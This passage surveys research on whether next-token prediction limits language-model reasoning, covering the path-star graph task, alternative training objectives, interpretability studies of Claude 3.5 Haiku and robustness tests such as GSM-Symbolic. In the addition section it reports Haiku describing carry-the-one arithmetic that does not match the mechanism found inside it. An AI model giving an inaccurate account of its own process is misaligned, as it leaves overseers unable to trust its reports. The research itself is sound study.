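When a small next-token predictor fails at a task, the cause may be its data, its network or its training objective. Most of the experiments so far varied the data or the network. In others, researchers keep the task and the network the same and change the objective. If the network then learns a task it couldn't learn by next-token prediction, the objective was at least part of the problem.

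### The path-star task

For the best-known experiment of this kind, Bachmann and Nagarajan invented a route-finding problem that is easy for a person. It uses a path-star graph, in which several chains of points, called nodes, branch out from a central node. The model reads a list of the links in random order, along with the central node and the end of one branch, and has to write the path from the centre to that end.

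Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives a small example in which three branches start at a central node, 4. The branches are 4, 9, 1, 3; 4, 8, 2, 7; and 4, 5, 10, 6. The input might list the links as "2 7, 4 9, 5 10, 1 3, 8 2, 4 5, 9 1, 10 6, 4 8", followed by a request for the path from 4 to 7. The answer is 4, 8, 2, 7.

The path is easy to find by working backward from 7. The only link to 7 comes from 2, and the only link to 2 comes from 8, which is next to the centre. Someone who starts from 4 has to choose between 9, 8 and 5, and can't tell which is right without following the branches. After that choice, they only have to follow the links.

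Teacher forcing gives the model the true earlier nodes each time it predicts the next one, which makes most of the answer very easy.

| Answer so far | Node to predict | Easiest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | Trace the branch back from 7 |
| 4, 8 | 2 | Find the link that starts at 8 |
| 4, 8, 2 | 7 | Find the link that starts at 2 |

Bachmann and Nagarajan call this link-following the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary movements. The cheat takes a single look-up, so a network learns it quickly. After that, the network learns nothing more from the later nodes in the answer, although it could have learned from them how to work back from the goal. It can still learn only from the choice of branch.

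The network gets no partial credit on that choice. Suppose tracing a branch takes four steps, and the network could perform any of ten simple operations at each step. There are then 10,000 combinations, and one with three of the four steps correct predicts the branch no better than guessing. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn from this one token grows exponentially with the number of steps. They acknowledge an exception, which matters here because the path-star task repeats the same operation at every step. A network already inclined to repeat operations would have far fewer combinations to search.

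### Chance accuracy, and two ways around it

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three networks on 200,000 graphs each. The first was a small GPT-style transformer with random initial weights, the second was GPT-2 Large, which had already been trained on ordinary text, and the third was Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention. The test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs and differed only in their node numbers and the order of their links, so the models had practised everything the test required.

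The researchers also tried two variations. In one, the model wrote the path backwards, from the goal to the centre. In the other, which they call teacherless training, they replaced the answer nodes in the input with copies of a placeholder, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. The table shows the percentage of correct paths on graphs whose paths have five nodes, including the centre.

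| Network | Branches | Usual training | Path reversed | Earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT | 2 | 49.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Small GPT | 5 | 19.1 | 100 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| GPT-2 Large | 5 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| Mamba | 2 | 48.5 | 98.5 | 0.0 |
| Mamba | 5 | 20.2 | 99.1 | 0.0 |

With the usual training, every network did about as well as choosing one of the d branches at random, which succeeds one time in d. Yet training had continued until the networks got the training examples right, so they must have memorised which branch to choose for those graphs without learning how to choose for new ones.

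Bachmann and Nagarajan tested for the cheat by starting the models down a randomly chosen branch. On graphs with up to ten branches, the models followed that branch to its end at least 95.9 percent of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. Accumulating errors didn't explain the failure, since a model that received the correct branch could follow it almost perfectly for 40 nodes.

Reversing the path solved the problem because every step then has only one possible link. Hiding the answer during training worked less reliably, and the networks that scored zero with this method couldn't fit even their training data. In one case where it worked, GPT-2 Large became accurate first on the nodes nearest the goal, so it had apparently learned to work backward from the goal without being told to.

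The comparison between hidden-answer and usual training shows that next-token prediction can fail to teach a task that the same network can learn from another objective, so the failure isn't just a limit on what the network can represent. But the reversed version uses next-token prediction too, with the same loss and teacher forcing, and it succeeds almost everywhere. The failure therefore depends on combining this objective with an answer that begins with its hardest token and shows no working. It doesn't show that next-token predictors are unable to reason in general. A model that could write the path backwards before answering would have a chain of thought for the part that these models couldn't learn. For this reason, Bachmann and Nagarajan see no conflict with Malach's theorem, which assumes that the training text spells out the steps.

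Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the problem is wider, but say it is unclear whether it affects ordinary text. They imagine a story in which Bob betrays his friend Alex and later turns out to be a double agent. The writer must have planned the revelation before writing the betrayal. A model in training is given the betrayal before it has to predict the revelation, so it may learn to predict the revelation from earlier clues and never learn to plan one. In their other experiment, on adding three-digit numbers, models needed fewer examples with hidden-answer training than with the usual kind, and fewer still when the digits of the sum were reversed.

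### Why the choice of branch is hard to learn

Frydenlund repeated the experiment with a smaller transformer and two million graphs. With two to five branches, none of the 11 runs for each number of branches learned the task, but all of them learned the reversed version. The model still failed when he trained it to predict only the node after the centre, which left no path for it to copy. The cheat therefore prevents learning by removing the training signal from the rest of the answer, leaving a single token, which is too little to learn from.

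Frydenlund got every run to succeed with ordinary next-token prediction by putting the question before the graph and keeping each branch's links together and in order. However, these changes make the task much easier, because the right branch always starts a fixed number of places before its end, so the model can count back to it. More usefully, he proved that an ordinary transformer can represent a solution to the original task with shuffled links, even though training doesn't find it.

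Frydenlund's later paper, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), offers a stronger reply to Bachmann and Nagarajan. Frydenlund trained eight-layer transformers on up to 100 million newly generated graphs, so there was no fixed set to memorise. The models still could not learn the original task, even with only nine nodes. Training failed to find the right method in this setting, even though learning to choose the correct branch instead of guessing among d branches would have lowered the loss on that token from ln d to nearly zero.

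Several small changes then made the task learnable while keeping the links shuffled. They included hiding or scrambling some of the earlier answer nodes during training, mixing branches of different lengths, writing questions that name a random node on the branch instead of always its end, and training on certain branching trees before testing on path-star graphs. All of these still train the model to predict the next token.

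Frydenlund argues that each change supplies easier versions of the same problem. If the question names a node one link away from the right choice, the model can learn to go back one link, then two, and so on. The original task always requires the whole sequence at once. On this account, the difficulty comes from how the training examples present the task, and next-token prediction is enough once the examples break it into smaller steps.

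Frydenlund also doubts that planning has much to do with the difficulty. In another experiment, the model had to list the first node of every branch alongside the node at its end. This requires no decision about which branch to take, yet models learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. They could name the first nodes but couldn't match them to the right ends. He concludes that the hard part is joining shuffled links into a chain. Deduction from several premises requires something similar, so the failure still matters for reasoning even if it isn't a failure of planning.

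None of these remedies worked well as the graphs grew, and the largest he tried had five branches or paths of 15 nodes. His results refute the claim that next-token prediction cannot learn this task, but not the weaker claim, which Bachmann and Nagarajan also make, that it may be an inefficient way to learn such tasks.

### Putting the future into the text

The training text can also supply the missing instruction. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) copy part of the answer to an earlier position and enclose it in special markers. In the example above, the answer "4, 8, 2, 7" might become "4, [coming later: 2], 8, 2, 7". The model still predicts one token at a time with cross-entropy loss, but it now has to predict the 2 before it has seen the 8, so it can't find the 2 by following a link forward from the 8. It can find the 2 by going back one link from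 the goal, and the 8 by going back one more.

Thankaraj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a model with a billion weights, on 200,000 examples, about half of them altered in this way. Ordinary next-token training left it at chance, with 50 percent accuracy on two branches, 20 percent on five and 5 percent on twenty. Training on the altered text raised all three to 100 percent, even when the model answered without any inserted nodes. On the harder ten-node paths, the model stayed near 50 percent when it answered directly but reached 91 percent when it first wrote its own guess at some later nodes.

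In the same paper, a version of Llama 3.2 with three billion weights perfectly solved graphs with two and five branches and five-node paths after ordinary next-token training. It still performed at chance with twenty branches or with ten-node paths. Bachmann and Nagarajan had warned that some pretrained models might manage the task, for instance if they had seen route-finding worked out step by step. The experiment doesn't show what the larger model had that the smaller one lacked, but next-token prediction evidently fails on path-star graphs only for certain networks and graph sizes.

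Thankaraj and colleagues also trained models on short children's stories, with later sentences inserted early. When they specified a sentence for the story to reach, GPT-4, used as the judge, chose the new model's story over the ordinary model's about 77 percent of the time. When both models wrote freely, it chose the new model's story only 40 percent of the time. The method made stories easier to steer, but these results give little evidence that it improved the model's ability to plan them unprompted.

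### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction changes the training objective by giving the network several outputs, one trained to predict the next token, another to predict the token after that, and so on. When the model is in use, it can still write one token at a time without the extra outputs. Some companies already train large models such as DeepSeek-V3 this way, so even the first stage of training isn't always plain next-token prediction.

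Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, compared training objectives on path-star graphs with two branches and five-node paths. A 16-million-weight transformer trained to predict two tokens ahead reached 100 percent accuracy with 500,000 training examples. The same network trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50 percent, however much data it had.

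They then removed the cheat by using a tree that branches at every node along the way, so that the previous node never determines the next one. Next-token prediction began to learn this task, and improved with more data and larger networks. Multi-token prediction still did better in most cases, so its advantage can't come only from preventing the cheat.

Two other tasks show how much the size of the advantage varies. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 19 from 11, 14, 40 and 97 with (97 − 40) / (14 − 11). Accuracy rose from 60.3 percent with next-token prediction to 64.9 percent with seven-token prediction. On logical satisfiability problems, it rose from 10.4 to 87.5 percent.

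Huang and colleagues explain the advantage with a two-layer transformer and a very small graph. Its input is "3 7 6 0 7 2 3 6 0 3", which lists the links 3–7, 6–0, 7–2 and 3–6, then the goal, 0, and the start, 3. The next node to write is 6. The network can find it with two look-ups:

1. In the first layer, each position collects the token just before it. The final 3 collects the goal, 0, and the 0 in the link "6 0" collects 6.
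2. In the second layer, the final position, which now holds a 0, finds the matching 0 in the list of links and reads what that position collected. The result is 6.

The network has worked backwards from the goal. The second layer is useless, however, until the first has learned to attend one position back. Two-token prediction trains the first layer to do this directly, because the token after next is the goal, which is always in the second-to-last position of the input. With next-token prediction, the target is 6, which is never in that position. Huang and colleagues prove that the first updates then move the first layer away from the solution by making it attend elsewhere.

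The proof covers a simplified network on this one small graph. It also assumes that the two layers learn one after the other and that the input puts the goal right before the start. Huang and colleagues found similar attention patterns in a standard eight-layer transformer on graphs with five branches, which suggests that the mechanism isn't confined to the simplified case. A network could in principle reach the same solution under either objective, but the objectives differ in whether gradient descent finds it.

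### Rewarding thought before the next token

In all these experiments the model predicts each token directly. Some researchers instead have it write a chain of thought before predicting a token of ordinary text, and use reinforcement learning to favour the thoughts that improve the prediction. Any document can then supply problems with known answers, so the training needs no separate checker.

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a model reason before predicting the next token, then gave it a reward of 1 if the prediction matched the text and 0 otherwise. They trained a model with 14 billion weights this way on 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions, skipping tokens that were easy to guess. Before this training, on the easiest group of the remaining tokens, the model was right 41.6 percent of the time when it predicted directly but only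 3.3 percent when it reasoned first. After training, it was right 45.1 percent of the time with reasoning. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and problem-solving, rose from 68.9 to 71.1 percent.

Those gains are hard to credit to the objective alone. The starting model had already learned to reason at length by imitating a stronger one. Dong and colleagues compared their method with further next-token training on the same text. Their method raised the model's score on a set of reasoning problems from 51.2 to 56.3 percent, while next-token training lowered it to 10.7 percent. But the two methods didn't use the same amount of computation. The drop may also have happened because training on plain text made the model stop writing out its reasoning, in which case it would be weak evidence about next-token prediction as a way of training a base model.

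Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, ran a better-controlled test. They reward a thought by how much it raises the probability of the actual next token:

reward = log P(token | text so far and thought) − log P(token | text so far).

The second term comes from a slowly updated copy of the model, which predicts without writing a thought. If a thought raises the probability of "twelve" after "Seven plus five is" from 0.5 to 0.9, its reward is ln 0.9 − ln 0.5, or about 0.59. A thought that lowered the probability to 0.25 would get about −0.69. Unlike a reward of 1 or 0, this one gives a thought credit for making the answer more likely.

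Writing thoughts makes training take much more computation, so Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training on the same text and with ordinary training that used the same amount of computation. They started from a base model with 1.7 billion weights and averaged the scores over mathematics and science tests.

| Further training | Tokens of text | Average score |
|---|---|---|
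| None | 0 | 34.2 |
| Next-token prediction, same text | 170 million | 35.0 |
| Next-token prediction, same computation | 6 billion | 38.0 |
| Reward for useful thoughts | 170 million | 43.4 |

The advantage persists at equal computation, although it shrinks from more than eight points to about five. It also depends on letting the model think at sufficient length. In a related experiment, the average score was 42.2 with thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens, but only 11.5 with a limit of 64, far below the untrained model's average.

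The evidence from larger models is less clear. Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied their method to a version of a 12-billion-weight model from late in its pretraining, using 250 million tokens. They compared the result with a version that had continued ordinary pretraining for about 200 billion more tokens, and so had probably used more computation. The average score was 61.3 with the new method and 42.8 with ordinary pretraining, but on one set of competition mathematics problems the new method scored lower, at 57.2 compared with 70.6. A 14-billion-weight model improved from 60.7 to 65.0, but it was compared with the same model before the extra training.

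The lead also narrowed after both versions went through the same post-training, falling from 18.5 points to 2.8 for the 12-billion-weight model. In a similar comparison at 1.7 billion weights, matched for text but not for computation, it fell from 5.2 points to 2.6. Ordinary post-training apparently teaches much of what the new reward taught, perhaps the habit of working through a problem before answering.

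Rewarding a thought only for supporting the word that actually came next ignores other plausible words. If a text says that Mary works in a hospital and continues "Mary is a", the next word might be "nurse", but "doctor" would fit just as well. A model rewarded only for "nurse" may learn to write confident arguments for whichever word it already preferred. *BOW* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tries to fix this by training the model to describe the range of plausible next words. A separate, unchanging model reads only this description, without the original text, and the reward depends on the probability it gives to the real next word.

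Shen and colleagues trained two existing chat models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on about 45,000 passages from narrative prose and tested them on ten reasoning benchmarks. The full method raised the average by about 1.2 points for one model and 0.3 for the other, though some scores fell. It helped more with ambiguous language, where the trained models were less likely to settle on one meaning of a word too early. When Shen and colleagues tried a right-or-wrong reward like that of Dong and colleagues, both models scored lower on all ten benchmarks. The starting models and the kind of text were different, so this doesn't contradict the earlier gains, but it suggests that those gains depend on such conditions.

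None of these three studies uses a model with more than 14 billion weights, and all of them start with models already trained on ordinary next-token prediction. That earlier training is presumably how the models learned to write useful thoughts. The experiments can therefore show that rewarding thought adds something to next-token prediction, but not that it could replace it.

These experiments also still train models to predict text. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that their expected reward equals the amount by which a thought lowers the cross-entropy loss on the next token. Training therefore favors thoughts that make the text easier to predict, so a critic could still say that the model has learned only to predict the next token. That description would apply equally well to the ordinary model, which scored five points lower with the same computation.

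Rewarding a correct final answer departs further from predicting text. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes small transformers trained to find the parity of 50 bits. When few training examples included long step-by-step working, models trained only on next-token prediction failed on new inputs. The same models did better after further training that rewarded a correct final token.

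## What is found inside trained language models

The training objective scores a model's predictions but doesn't specify how the network computes them. To find out, researchers have to examine the network. In Othello-GPT, they changed the internal representation of the board and saw the predicted moves change. A large language model is harder to examine because it handles almost any subject and nobody knows beforehand which quantities it represents.

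### How researchers trace a computation

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, traces computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. The researchers first trained a second network to imitate the parts of the model that process each token position separately. This network has 30 million units called features. Only a few are active on any given text, and each tends to respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas. The researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

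For a given prompt, they then calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others and the final output, and draw the strongest connections as a diagram. The diagram describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, they suppress or strengthen a group of features in the real model and see whether the output changes as the diagram predicts. They choose the labels and groups before measuring any effects.

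This kind of test bears directly on the dispute, because critics who think a model only recalls which words go together and defenders who think it works through an intermediate step should expect different results when researchers alter that step.

Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. The imitation leaves part of the model's activity unexplained. It also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't show why the model attends to one word and not another. The examples can show that a mechanism exists in this model, but not how often the model uses it.

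### From Dallas to Austin

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the language model Haiku answers "Austin". It might have stored a link between the two cities, or it might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then find the capital of Texas. A diagram of the model's computation shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". Interventions on the model gave results consistent with these two steps.

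| Change inside the model | What the model then wrote |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | Capitals of other states |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | Words that aren't capitals |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | Sacramento |

The last result is the most informative. The researchers took the California features from a separate prompt about Oakland, and the model's own prompt still said "Dallas". A stored link from Dallas to Austin would not produce "Sacramento", so the intermediate step evidently contributes to the answer. The model never wrote that step down, so it wasn't copying the form of a worked solution.

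The diagram also shows a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the two-step inference and a shortcut work side by side, so the model may be both reasoning and remembering even when it produces a single token. The inference is also modest, since it combines two well-known facts. When the researchers substituted a place that isn't a US state, they sometimes had to strengthen its features more before the answer changed, which suggests that the second step depends somewhat on the kind of place it receives.

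### Adding without carrying

When Haiku is asked to add 36 and 59, it uses two paths at once. One estimates that the answer is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, in effect applying a memorised fact that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

This method can be perfectly reliable, though it differs from the one children learn at school. If the estimate is always less than 5 away from the true sum, and the last digit is right, then the number nearest the estimate with that last digit must be the true sum. However, when the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which matches what people write about addition but not what the researchers found inside the model.

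The last-digit feature also works in texts that contain no plus sign. In a list of scientific references, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active, and when the researchers replaced it with the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. So the model can use at least part of its addition mechanism in different subjects.

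Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a less orderly process in four pretrained models, including two sizes of Llama 3. They looked at neurons, the individual units of the network, while the models answered problems such as 226 − 68. One neuron favoured all answers between 150 and 180. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. Each neuron adds a little to the score of some possible answers, and the model gets the problem right if 158 has the highest total.

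In the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers, or 1.5 percent of each layer's neurons, accounted for most of the performance. The researchers could match 91 percent of these neurons to a simple numerical pattern. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on the problems that fit it fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 percent. Accuracy didn't fall further partly because neurons for other patterns still supported the answer.

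Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. The heuristics are imperfect. Problems the model got wrong matched more heuristic neurons, on average, than problems it got right, but together those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support. In Pythia, a model with published copies from throughout its training, the heuristics were already the main mechanism in the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic. They developed gradually from there, with no sign that they had replaced a different method.

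The models had to answer immediately, and they read each number, up to 1,000 in Llama 3, as a single token. The school method works on separate digits, so Nikankin and colleagues caution that a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently. Malach's small network learned long multiplication from texts that showed every step. A model trained mostly on sums followed directly by their answers has had less opportunity to learn such a procedure.

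### Measuring a line of text

The sums and capitals are problems that people set for a model, but *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies a task that occurs constantly in ordinary training text. Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so the model has to predict when a line will end. This is literally next-token prediction. Scott Alexander cites the study in his reply to the critics.

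In one example, no line is longer than 50 characters. The last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The next word should be "aluminum", but adding a space and that word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the next token should be a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to only 46 characters, so the model should write it. People can see how much room is left, but the model receives only a list of tokens, which aren't marked with the number of characters they contain.

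Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku solves the problem in the following steps:

1. It adds up the lengths of the tokens to estimate how many characters are in the current line.
2. It estimates the width of earlier lines in a similar way.
3. It compares the two to estimate how much room is left.
4. It compares the room left with the length of the word it is about to write.

The network represents the character count as a position along a curve. In step 3, certain attention components compare the count with the line width by rotating this curve so that it lines up with the curve for line width just before the line is full. Several components do this at slightly different distances from the end of the line, and together they give a more precise estimate than any one alone. The same mechanism worked for line widths from 15 to 150 characters, and the model usually predicted the breaks correctly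 by the third line.

The researchers tested this account by removing the character count from the network's activations. Predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the count of 42 with other values, they could change whether the model ended the line. They also created something like an optical illusion by inserting "@@" into the aluminum example, which disrupted the prediction of a line break. This symbol marks a new starting point in some records of code changes, and some of the counting components respond to it. Most of the other 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

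Some details remain unexplained, such as how the model settles on a width when earlier lines differ. Gurnee and colleagues also describe much of the process as perception, and few people would call judging the length of a line reasoning. But the study, like the Othello experiment, is evidence against the claim that a next-token predictor contains only word statistics. Haiku has had post-training, but its ability to predict line breaks probably comes from pretraining. Earlier researchers found the same ability even in a tiny version of Pythia, with 70 million weights.

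### Preparing for later tokens

A network trained to predict the next token can also learn to compute things at one position that help it predict later tokens. The training loss adds up the errors at every position, and later positions can use what the network computed at earlier ones. Training can therefore change the computation at the tenth token because the change helps predict the fiftieth.

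In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) measured how much this matters. They distinguish "pre-caching", in which the network computes something now because it will be useful later, from "breadcrumbs", in which later positions reuse what the current prediction needed anyway. To separate the two, they trained some networks "myopically", so that errors at later positions could not affect what the networks learned to compute at earlier ones.

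The first experiment used a task that rewards preparation. A small network reads a stream of random numbers and usually repeats the current one. Once in a hundred times, it must instead calculate sin(10x) for each of the previous ten numbers and give the total. The network does best if it calculates each sine as the number arrives, though about 90 percent of these results will never be needed. The ordinary network learned to do this and had an error of 0.096. The myopic network had an error of 1.10, hardly better than the 1.26 it would get by always answering zero.

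The results on ordinary text were different. When Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 from scratch, its loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model kept about 94 percent of the benefit of seeing earlier text, so breadcrumbs explain most of what a small model does. When they further trained existing Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights, preparation mattered more in the larger ones.

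### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Planning requires choosing earlier words to suit a later one, not just storing something useful. Lindsey and colleagues looked for this in rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, so it had not left the rhyme until the end.

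Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model end the line with "a powerful habit" instead and drop the word "like," which had led up to "rabbit." The researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 percent of the time. A line about moonlight that had ended in "night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green." In the couplet about the carrot, changing the planned word worked only at the line break, where the plan seemed to be. The researchers found such features in only about half the poems they examined.

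Haiku had post-training, so its planning may not come from next-token prediction alone, and tests of base models bear more directly on the argument. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object that the evidence from Haiku consists of a few persuasive examples from a model that outsiders can't inspect. They used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, including base and instruction-tuned versions. They calculated the average difference in activations between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another, then added this difference at the end of a new first line. The models generally switched to the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed without the intervention.

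Maar and colleagues tested whether the rest of a couplet's second line led up to the rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked each model to finish the second line. Every model supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. This is weaker evidence of planning than it may seem, because a poem's subject also makes some words likely. A line about birds may lead to "wing" or "sing" without a plan to rhyme.

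In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) reached a more cautious conclusion about couplets after studying instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion weights. They could often change the rhyme in advance, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The models had selected a rhyme sound in advance but had not chosen the preceding words to lead to it.

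The same models did plan over a shorter distance. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". The largest model usually got "an" right, while the smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them corrected many errors.

Other studies disagree about how large a model must be to plan. Maar and colleagues report planning in models with a billion weights, but among the Qwen3 and Llama 3 models tested in *Where's the Plan?* (2026), only the largest showed clear signs of gathering rhyme information at the line break. Planning also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models usually prepared for only the next few tokens but looked further ahead when trained on a task that required it, even when the training objective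 was next-token prediction.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of a base model with its tuned version, using Gemma 2 with two billion weights. The model completed the carrot couplet with "habit" but showed no sign of choosing the word in advance. It did sometimes plan on short programming problems. One problem asks for the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with n layers, which is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Features for the later "2" were already active before the tuned model wrote the first bracket, and suppressing them led it to write a different, incorrect program.

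The base model prepared for the same "2", but also for a minus sign from a wrong formula, and it wrote the wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, it wrote the right one. The base model solved 7 of the 13 problems on which the tuned model planned, and all 11 on which the tuned model improvised. The comparison favours the tuned model, because the researchers included only problems that it had solved. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves planning that next-token training has already produced.

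Hanna and Ameisen, drawing on Bachmann and Nagarajan, suggest that teacher forcing may nevertheless give a model little incentive to plan. A model that fails to predict "an" still receives it before it has to predict "accountant", whereas a model that learns from its own output would have to continue from its mistake.

### Whether heuristics count as reasoning

A critic could accept all these findings and still call the mechanisms associations. A neuron that responds to certain subtractions and favours answers from 150 to 180 does look like an association. But it associates quantities rather than words that often appear together, and the character counts in the line-break study are not visible in the tokens. Whether such mechanisms amount to reasoning depends on which of the three senses of the word we use.

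In the permissive sense of reasoning, heuristics are enough if they give correct answers to new problems. There are only about a million pairs of numbers below 1,000, so a model may well have seen many of the sums in a test. But Nikankin and colleagues looked inside their models and showed that they weren't mainly retrieving stored answers. These models reason in the permissive sense to the extent that their heuristics work, though the heuristics sometimes fail.

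The Dallas example fits well with the sense of reasoning in which each step must support the next, since replacing Texas with California changes the answer accordingly. Addition in Haiku is a less clear case, because the estimate and the last digit don't follow from each other. They are like two independent clues that each narrow down the answer and together determine it. The heuristics in Nikankin's models are further from a chain of steps, because most of them only add to the scores of possible answers. This might still count as inference on Buckner's account, which allows inference by similarity, but it would not on Boghossian's unless the model also took the clues to support the answer.

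A bag of heuristics fails the formal standard because a rule of subtraction applies equally to every pair of numbers, while these models' success depends on how well their neurons cover a particular pair. The line-break mechanism comes closer, because it makes the same comparison at any width in the range tested. But a formal procedure for counting characters would count "@@" as two more characters, and in Haiku "@@" can throw off the count.

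## Tests of reasoning in large language models

Researchers can trace only some of a large model's computations, so most of the evidence about whether these models reason comes from their answers to test questions. A right answer to a familiar question shows little, because the question may have been in the model's training data. Researchers therefore change a question's names, numbers or wording to make it unfamiliar, but keep its logic the same. A model that follows the logic should still succeed, while one that only continues familiar text should fail.

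Grzankowski and colleagues call the argument behind such tests the "robustness strategy". It runs roughly as follows.

1. If a model has an ability, it should do well on every type of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails on some task of this type.
3. We should therefore be less confident that the model has the ability, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

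They compare this to a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor might reasonably suspect that the student had memorised the answers. Unlike the superfluity and exclusion arguments, this one doesn't depend on how the model was trained. Its conclusion is only that we should be less confident, and how much less depends on what else could explain the failure.

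### New names, new numbers and an irrelevant clause

The best-known test of this kind is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple built from GSM8K. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems that many models have probably seen in training. The researchers tested 25 models on 50 versions of each of 100 templates. Most of the models were open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and four were from OpenAI.

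When the researchers changed only the names, average scores stayed close to those on the original problems, though they varied from one set of 100 questions to the next. Changing the numbers lowered the averages and made the scores vary more. The researchers also made the problems longer. In the shorter version of one problem, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. A harder version adds a third rate of $0.30 after 25 minutes, which lowers the total to $24. The hardest version also takes 25 percent off any bill over $10, which lowers it to $18.

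One test used math problems with an added clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, since the small kiwis still count. Llama 3 and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five and answered 185.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models. OpenAI trained o1-mini and o1-preview to reason at length before answering.

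| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

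The irrelevant clause lowered Phi-3-mini's accuracy by more than 65 percentage points. The larger models did well on problems with new numbers and extra steps, but the clause lowered even o1-preview's accuracy by over 15 points. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem, without the irrelevant clause, usually didn't help, but it helped some of the weaker models a lot.

Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match a question to similar ones from training and imitate the steps used to solve them. For example, they found that models often treated the word "discount" as an instruction to multiply, whatever the context. They base this conclusion on the models' errors, not on the training objective alone. Better results, or a better explanation of the errors, would therefore count against it.

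### Chance and larger numbers

Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. If a model has an 80 percent chance of answering each question correctly, its score on 100 questions will often be anywhere from 72 to 88. Desi Ivanova and two colleagues made this objection in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025). They compared each model's score on the original problems with its score on versions with new names and numbers, and found no statistically significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. On the new versions, three models did significantly worse and one did significantly better. Across all the models together, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

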